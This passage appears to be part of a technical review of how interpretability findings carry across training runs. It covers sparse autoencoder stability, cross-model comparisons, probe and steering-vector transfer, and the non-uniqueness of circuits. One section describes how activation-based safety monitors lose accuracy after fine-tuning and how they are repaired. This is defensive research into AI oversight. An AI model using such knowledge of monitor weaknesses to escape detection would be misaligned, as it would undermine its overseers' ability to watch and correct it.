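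Gerasimov and colleagues also switched off random groups of latents and fed the rebuilt activations back into GPT-2. Unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens and stable ones on 0.44 per cent, so the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents to compensate. Switching off the unstable groups still had much less effect on the rebuilding error and next-token prediction than switching off the stable groups.

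According to automatic descriptions, unstable latents also responded mostly to spelling, such as words that begin with "wr", while stable latents responded more often to phrases and meanings, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable ones. GPT-5 predicted from the descriptions alone whether a latent was stable, with 88 per cent accuracy.

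An SAE could in principle find stable latents in any network, because text itself contains regularities. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable latents disappeared, even though automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. The stability therefore reflects something GPT-2 learned in training, and a latent with a convincing description will not necessarily recur.

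### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of many possible axes for a subspace that every SAE finds. The turned axes in the plane illustrate the second possibility, although each has a cosine of 0.71 with an original axis and would narrowly pass as a match. Axes can differ more in higher dimensions. In four dimensions, a turn can give every new axis a cosine of exactly 0.5 or −0.5 with every old one. Two SAEs using these two sets of axes would have no matching latents, even though they describe the same subspace.

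Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such subspaces by collecting the decoder directions of all the unstable latents in one SAE and finding the axes along which they varied most. These axes accounted for the unstable latents of other SAEs nearly as well as for those of the first. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one SAE worked about equally well on another. The unstable latents thus lie in much the same region each time, even though the individual directions don't recur.

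However, the region is far larger than a plane. The unstable latents effectively spread over 59 to 65 per cent of the dimensions of the residual stream, against about 80 per cent for the stable ones. A subspace of that size would capture a large part of any direction by chance, so the finding does not identify small groups of latents that represent the same thing.

A synthetic test shows that the proposed mechanism can work. Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations by adding up random selections from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, 80 of them unrestricted and 20 in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds nearly always recovered the unrestricted directions, but a latent for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A direction chosen at random in the plane would match about as often, because a quarter of the circle lies within a cosine of at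 least 0.7 of any given direction. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real language model arises in the same way.

A latent could also seem stable only because it sits among so many similar directions that another SAE is bound to have one nearby. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents with close neighbours in their own SAE were more likely to recur. They had expected the opposite, because they thought every SAE has to find an isolated direction but can divide up a crowded region in many ways. They then compared when the latents were active. Matched latents had a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had at most 0.03, so most matches were real counterparts and not just neighbours.

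Researchers can calculate how crowded a latent is from a single SAE, so crowding can warn them which latents to distrust without training another. Given a stable and an unstable latent, crowding alone is enough to pick out the stable one about 82 per cent of the time. Adding five other measurements, such as how strongly the latent activates, raises this to 87 per cent.

### The effect of size and type

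Agreement depends heavily on how researchers build the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs shared fewer latents when the dictionary was larger or when more latents could be active at once. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same difference between types on GPT-2. Their table includes JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned threshold:

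| Type of SAE | Latents active at once | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Within each type, the SAEs that rebuilt the activations more accurately had fewer stable latents. But an SAE can have fewer unstable latents without being less accurate. The SAEs in the last TopK and JumpReLU rows have the same explained variance, but the TopK SAE has three times as many unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also built SAEs from the latents that recurred most often across many runs. After brief further training, these rebuilt the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, with far fewer unstable latents.

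SAEs can disagree even when there is a fixed list of features to find, so their disagreement doesn't show that the network lacks one, though some researchers doubt that such a list exists for other reasons. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated artificial activations from a known dictionary and measured how closely SAEs recovered it. With 3,072 true directions in a 768-dimensional space, TopK SAEs recovered them almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98. With 12,288 true directions, the average fell to 0.18. This sensitivity to the setting may help explain why *Position* reports that TopK SAEs can reach high agreement while other studies find little.

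Choi and colleagues trace part of the failure to the encoder, which has to calculate all the latents in a single step. When they kept an SAE's dictionary fixed and searched for the best latents separately for each input, the latents came much closer to the true ones if the dictionary was already good. Using this slower search in place of the encoder throughout training recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On real vision and language models, the resulting dictionaries from different seeds agreed 17.6 per cent better than the average for six kinds of SAE, and the latents' activity agreed 35.9 per cent better. Since the networks had not changed, that part of the disagreement must have come from the tool.

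### Rebuilding settles before agreement does

Researchers often stop training an SAE when its reconstruction error levels off. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) shows that this can be far too early for the dictionary to be reproducible. Liu trained SAEs with different seeds on a small transformer that had been trained on addition modulo 113. Their reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20. To measure how well two SAEs agreed, Liu found the closest direction in one for each decoder direction in the other, then averaged the cosine similarities. This average kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73.

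A score of 0.73 is only 2.44 times the chance level, because random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.30. On one layer of Pythia-410M, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level for dictionaries of very different sizes once they had trained long enough. This suggests that some of the apparent effect of dictionary size comes from stopping training too soon.

Agreement can also rise temporarily because of how SAEs are trained. When Liu restarted inactive latents during training, a common way to keep them in use, the score jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts. Measuring agreement at epoch 10 would have overstated how reproducible the final SAEs were.

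*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar delay. In short training runs, the reconstruction error could appear to have settled while agreement between the dictionaries was still within 1.5 per cent of the chance level. Longer training made the dictionaries more similar, but agreement on when latents are active and what they do took even longer to develop.

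Training SAEs for longer does not remove all the disagreement between them. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, even after 10 billion tokens, while the share of stable latents was still rising slowly. Many SAEs in the literature were trained on far less data, so longer training would probably remove some of their disagreement but not all of it.

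### A dictionary of fifteen latents

Very small dictionaries can be much more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs to sort the steps that a language model writes while reasoning. They averaged the activations over each sentence and gave the SAE only a handful of latents, one for each kind of step they expected to find. For the 7-billion-weight model Open-Reasoner-Zero, they chose 15 latents and trained the SAE with five seeds. Using Paulo and Belrose's method, they matched 14 of the 15 latents (93.3 per cent), with an average cosine similarity of 0.886.

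This is consistent with the 30 per cent on Llama, because the two SAEs differ so much in size. The large one has many more latents than the layer has dimensions, so it can split a concept in several ways or use latents for rare spellings. The small one has to use its 15 latents for the largest differences between sentences, which are the same whatever the seed. It avoids much of the disagreement between seeds by leaving out the details that vary in larger SAEs. That may be enough for questions about broad categories, but 15 latents are too few to determine whether a network has a separate concept for cats.

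### Comparing different networks

Researchers use SAEs to compare networks because SAEs may separate concepts that share units. As *Features of SAEs are universal* describes, an SAE trained on one run usually fails when applied directly to another, so researchers typically train one on each network and look for latents that are active on the same text. The baseline is the agreement between two SAEs trained on the *same* network. If SAEs trained on different networks agree almost as well, little of their disagreement can be attributed to the networks.

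Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, made this comparison for Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, a language model that uses a different mechanism in place of attention. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty and 24,576 latents on every layer of both models. For each latent in Pythia, they then found the highest correlation with any latent in the other model, over a million tokens:

| Pythia compared with | Average best correlation |
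|---|---|
| The same Pythia model, SAEs with another seed | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs | below 0.2 |

SAEs on a single network already fall short of a correlation of 1 by 0.194, about 70 per cent of the 0.275 shortfall between the two Pythia models. Without this baseline, a reader might attribute the whole shortfall to differences between the networks. Changing the network's seed as well adds only 0.081, and changing the architecture adds another 0.044. These differences are a rough guide, since correlations don't simply add up. Mamba also has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each latent had twice as many candidates to match, which may have made Mamba look slightly more similar to Pythia than it is.

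The same experiment gives some support to the idea that networks share concepts but distribute them differently over their units. When Wang and colleagues matched single units between Pythia and Mamba instead of latents, most of the agreement disappeared. The average best correlation was only 0.291, against 0.078 for the random baseline.

The closest matches were mostly simple latents that respond to a particular word, letter or punctuation mark. More complex latents typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both latents in a pair clearly responded to the same theme, because each might respond most strongly to different examples. Wang and colleagues therefore could not identify any feature that belonged to only one of the two architectures, since a latent whose moderate correlation made it seem unique might just be complex.

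In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested the weaker claim that the relations among latents might be the same in two networks even if the latents themselves differ. For example, "king" might be related to "queen" in the same way in both dictionaries. They paired latents that were active on the same tokens, then compared the arrangement of the paired decoder directions. For two middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA, an average canonical correlation that ignores any linear map, gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between latents, gave only 0.195, though this was also far above chance. The gap fits the evidence that networks match more closely up to a linear map than in exact distances.

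These scores cover only the pairs of latents that Lan and colleagues kept, which in most comparisons were 10 to 30 per cent of the total. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose strongest tokens had nothing in common, and cases in which several latents had the same partner. The result shows that the networks share some well-organised groups of concepts, but not that their dictionaries as a whole have the same structure.

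The baseline is also uncertain. Lan and colleagues compared SAEs trained with different seeds on the same network. For a one-layer model trained on children's stories, SVCCA was 0.94. For Pythia-70M, it averaged only 0.376 between SAEs trained on the same layer. That is lower than the 0.70 between two different Gemma models, even though the Pythia SAEs were trained on a single network, so the scores don't depend only on how similar the networks are. The researchers trained the Pythia SAEs on only 100 million tokens, about 1 per cent of the data behind a public set of SAEs for the same model, and suspect that they captured features poorly.

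A baseline from one model therefore can't be applied to another, or to SAEs trained for longer. A fair comparison needs several SAEs of the same type, size and training length on each network, because with only one per network, the SAE's random seed is often the most likely explanation for a difference. If a latent for cats appears in nearly every SAE trained on one network and in almost none trained on the other, the seed is an unlikely explanation.

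## What interpretability findings can carry from one run to another

Interpretability researchers usually study one trained network, and their findings often name particular parts of it. For example, Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads that help Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", the word before "lamb" shows whether it means food or an animal. Head 2 in layer 3 directed an average of 76 per cent of its attention from the ambiguous word to this clue, far more than most other heads. Switching off the heads that behaved this way made the model worse at separating the senses.

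If someone trains Pythia-14M again from a new seed, there is no reason to expect head 2 in particular to perform this function, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The layer number is less arbitrary, since layers run in a fixed sequence. Only more training runs can show whether any head learns the function at all.

The description of what these heads do also needs care. In the original sentences, the clue always came immediately before the ambiguous word. When Rivière and Trott put words in between ("tense kind of atmosphere") or used a verb as the clue, the behaviour of the heads in Pythia-14M only partly held up. These heads may partly be attending to whatever word comes before, and a new run could produce that simpler behaviour without the more specific one.

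### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which parts of two models can correspond. Applied to the head in Pythia-14M, they give five separate predictions about a new run:

- Function: some head attends from ambiguous words to the clues.
- Development: the head takes on this role at about the same point in training.
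- Position: it is in layer 3, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relations: it works with the same kinds of parts as before. Induction heads, for instance, depend on an earlier head that attends to the previous token.
- Configuration: it occupies a similar region of weight space, or its activations have a similar geometry.

Trott considers function the only kind that two parts must share to count as doing the same thing. The others can make the match more convincing, and they can also come apart, as a test on heads that attend to the previous token shows. Trott used nine runs each of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and gave them ten English stories at 16 points in training. The score of head h on a sentence of n tokens was

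R_h = Σ_i A_h(i, i − 1) / (n − 1)

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A score of 1 means that the head always attends to the previous token.

The heads' time of appearance carried over between runs much better than their location. In every run, the highest score among the heads began to rise at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, with an expected onset between steps 512 and 2,000. The curves of two runs of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for runs of different sizes. But the strongest heads in Pythia-14M appeared in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

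Trott measured where heads attend but not what they contribute to predictions, so the test covers their development and position but not their function. Scoring the heads differently gave the same results for timing but not for position. All the runs also used the same learning-rate schedule, which may have helped to synchronise them. Larger models reached higher scores, but they also have more heads (384 in Pythia-410M and 24 in Pythia-14M), so their best head would tend to score higher even by chance.

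### What to refit

Interpretability tools depend on different kinds of correspondence, so they don't all fail in the same way when the model changes. The table gives the practical advice that the evidence below supports:

| Tool | After a new pre-training run | After fine-tuning the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Refit its weights and choose the layer again, or translate it | The direction often still works, but the threshold needs checking |
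| Steering vector | Rebuild or translate it, then set its strength again | Part of the effect often survives, so measure it again |
| Circuit diagram | Search for the parts again, and expect their number to vary | The same parts may keep their jobs, but repeat the interventions |
| Safety monitor | Refit it with new labels, or base it on anchors | Retest it, and realign the activations if it has failed |

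### Probes after fine-tuning

A probe's weights fit only the coordinates of the network it was trained on. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) derives that if two classes of input form equal round clouds, and the direction between them turns by an angle θ, an unchanged probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation between the classes. A turn of 30 degrees leaves 87 per cent. A random rotation would turn almost any direction by about 90 degrees, so a probe copied to a new pre-training run should fail if the runs differ by such a rotation.

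Fine-tuning turns directions much less. Tsatsos trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, then applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each model and to a version trained on reasoning texts written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction from harmless to harmful requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes' AUC, the chance that they rank a harmful request above a harmless one, was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation, more than the angle predicts, possibly because part of the turn was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

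A good ranking doesn't guarantee that the old threshold still works. On a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the probes raised false alarms for 29 to 42 per cent of them on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the reasoning models. The AUC was nearly unchanged on this set too, so checking it alone would have missed the problem.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the position where it is applied. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their fine-tuned versions, using probes for information about who wrote a text. The probes transferred between versions with little loss at positions within the text, but only partly at the last position, where the model forms its answer. A probe at that last position is therefore more likely to need refitting.

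Further pre-training can change the coordinates substantially. When McCann transferred an SAE between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single Pythia-70M run, its explained variance was −0.86. A fitted rotation raised this to 0.73. By contrast, *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes a type of probe that was trained at step 200,000 of a run and still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the end. The AUC of another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56 at later checkpoints, so transfer depends on the probe's design as well as the model's stability.

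### Steering vectors and circuits

In McCann's experiments, steering vectors copied unchanged between separately trained Pythia models did not work as intended, but fitted maps have transferred such vectors even between different model families. Within one family, a vector can keep some of its effect without a map. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes vectors that improve mathematical reasoning when added at every layer. Vectors trained on instruction-tuned or mathematics-tuned versions gave the base models 28 to 74 per cent of the gain from the base models' own vectors. This is a larger loss than Tsatsos found for probes, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. A vector can also have side effects in the new model that measuring the intended gain would not reveal.

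A circuit diagram lists the parts that perform a task, and even the number of parts can change with the seed. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a key to", where the right answer is "Anna". They replaced the activations of a set of heads with those from a different sentence and checked whether the answer changed to match that sentence. They defined the circuit's size as the smallest number of heads for which this worked more often than a chosen threshold.

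GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture but different seeds each needed two. With the threshold at 0.95, some of those five needed two heads and others three, though all the models were at least 98.9 per cent accurate. In one model, the circuit grew from two heads to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training. The threshold can make these jumps exaggerate the change inside the network, so the success rates are more informative than the number of heads.

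Fine-tuning seems to disturb circuits less. Tsatsos cites a 2024 study in which Prakash and colleagues traced how a model tracks which object has which property. After fine-tuning, the same components did the same job more strongly. But Tsatsos also cites a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which the way a model refuses requests depended on the fine-tuning method, and some methods produced a distinct mechanism. So when fine-tuning targets a behaviour, earlier findings about its circuit need new tests before they are reused.

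### Safety monitors

Companies often update a model after deploying it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of safety probe on two chat models, froze them, and tested them after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, reduced a probe's AUC by at least 0.05 in only about 2 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 per cent. The risk also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. The table covers all the updates together, and counts a probe as unusable if its AUC fell below 0.70:

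| Target of the monitor | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests the model should refuse | 7.9% | 0.0% |

These percentages come from 2,520 cases, but many differ only in the layer or in which part of the training data the probe used. The evidence is therefore closer to a detailed study of two models than to thousands of independent tests.

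The choice of concept may partly explain why the losses look inconsistent with Tsatsos's results. The most stable monitor in Duan's study used the same collection of prompts on which Tsatsos trained probes, so Tsatsos may have chosen a concept that survives fine-tuning unusually well. Duan also tested six fixed layers and read only the last token of each prompt, whereas Tsatsos selected the best layers and averaged over eight tokens.

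New probes recovered most of the lost performance, so most of the information was still in the updated models. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels, in all 111 cases that needed it, by realigning the updated model's activations with the original ones. Fine-tuning had evidently moved the relevant directions without erasing the concepts.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) adapted the anchor method for separately trained models. The method joined the activations from all layers into one vector and described each input by its angles to several hundred anchors. A probe trained on these angles in one model could then be applied to another, even if the two had different numbers of layers. The new model only had to process the anchors once, without labels. On average, the transferred probes kept at least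 85 per cent of the above-chance performance of probes trained on the new model.

Some probes transfer much worse than the average suggests. On one set of science questions, a probe that predicts the correct answer scored 99.4 on its own model and 99.2 on others, where 50 is chance. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the score fell from 89.1 to 72.5. Probes trained directly on each model still did well on TruthfulQA, so the models contained the information but arranged it differently. The unlabelled anchors would not reveal such a failure, so a transferred monitor still needs to be tested on the new model with labelled examples.

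Successful transfer doesn't prove that two models share a concept, because both receive the same text. A probe that mainly detects alarming words may transfer for that reason alone. Tsatsos therefore trained a classifier on only the text, not the activations. On the original prompts, it had an AUC of 0.73, well below the probes' 0.88 to 0.93. On the separate set, the classifier scored 0.64 and the weakest probe scored 0.67, so most of that probe's performance could have come from the wording.

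### Several explanations for one network

A deeper difficulty than the differences between networks is that even a single network with fixed weights can be explained in many ways. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on exclusive or, then tested every possible circuit, meaning every subset of units and connections that leads from inputs to output. They found 85 circuits that solved the task perfectly on their own. They then searched for ways to describe each circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that fit the activations, and found an average of about 536 descriptions per circuit.

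As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. Two researchers could therefore publish different circuits for the same network and both meet the usual standard. If they studied two different runs, finding different circuits would not show that the runs differ.

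*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a smaller example. A network has an input X that is 0 or 1, and two units, A and B, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. The network still works if either unit is removed, so A alone or B alone could explain its output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between these explanations, since each has one unit. But setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, while an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, so only the explanation with both units predicts the output in both cases.

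Better interventions can remove some of the ambiguity, though perhaps not all of it in large models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different parts but interchangeable functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), reasonable changes to the analysis also produced different circuits, but those circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits were common when a language model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Conclusions about the same units also differed completely depending on whether their activations were set to zero or replaced with those from other inputs.

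### Concepts without a direction of their own

Many tools assume that networks represent concepts as directions. The weak form of this assumption, that this is true of many concepts, has good support. The strong form, named the strong feature hypothesis in 2024, is that everything a network represents is a direction with one understandable meaning, so a complete list of directions would completely describe the network.

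The main argument against it is that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item. A chess program may prefer one move because a long search found that the alternative loses. That preference comes from the whole procedure, so the program doesn't need a direction for "this move is better". The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. Explicit representations also can't account for everything a system does, because something must use them, and explaining that use by another representation would repeat the problem.

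Even an explicit variable may have no meaning by itself. A program that repeats a step several times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the input or output, and only someone who understands the program can interpret it. In modular addition, a number's position on a circle is described by two coordinates, neither of which is a concept by itself. A list of directions can also get longer without improving our understanding. Four colours and five shapes need only nine directions, but a large enough SAE could learn a separate latent for each of the 20 combinations.

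A retrained model could learn the same procedure without having any matching direction, so failing to find the direction would be weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. The argument doesn't establish how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit, and the success of probes and steering vectors suggests that a useful part of it isn't tacit.

### Findings about a single model

If switching off a head in Pythia-14M makes the model worse at separating word senses, that causal finding remains true of Pythia-14M even if no other run has such a head. Trott accepts that researchers who only want to describe one model need not worry about generalisation. Generalisation becomes a concern when they study one model and then make claims about "language models" in general.

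Causal findings can also hold when several explanations exist, provided that researchers word them carefully. For example, the claim that two heads are enough to carry the answer can be true even if another pair is also enough, but the claim that they are the only mechanism can't. In seven chat models with up to 7.6 billion weights, He and colleagues tested claims of the first, more modest kind. Before each test, they registered the claim and an estimate of how many interventions it would need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits, with a guaranteed limit on the chance of error.

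Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This is convincing for a safety monitor, which only has to work on the model it monitors, whether or not the direction it uses would exist in another run. That applies only to the current version of the model, since nearly half of Duan's cases deteriorated substantially after fine-tuning. The reply is less helpful to someone who wants to know how a network works, because explanations that predict equally well can describe different algorithms.

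### What a study should report

Researchers who make a claim about more than one model should report how many seeds they tested. If an effect appears in five out of five independent runs, they can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in at least 55 per cent of such runs. With nine out of nine, that lower bound rises to 72 per cent, and with one out of one it is only 5 per cent. Most large models are trained only once, so researchers can either limit the claim to that model or test it on a family of smaller models with several seeds, such as Pythia.

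Researchers should describe their matching method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, including whether they looked for a counterpart only in the same layer or in the whole network, whether several parts could share one counterpart, and whether they fitted a rotation or a more flexible map. For circuits, they should also report how they switched off parts and what results they got with reasonable alternatives.

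The chance baseline has to involve as much searching as the real comparison. For single units, the baseline can be a randomly rotated layer. For SAEs, it is a comparison between SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds, and for a monitor, it is a classifier that sees only the text.

Researchers should state which sense of "the same" they mean, from equal behaviour to matching units, and whether they claim that runs share a function, the time it appears in training, or its position in the network. With invented numbers, a careful version of the claim about Pythia-14M might read: "In eight of nine runs, switching off one head in layer 3 or 4 impaired the separation of word senses more than switching off any of 20 randomly chosen heads." Other researchers could check this claim, and it would remain meaningful after a tenth run.
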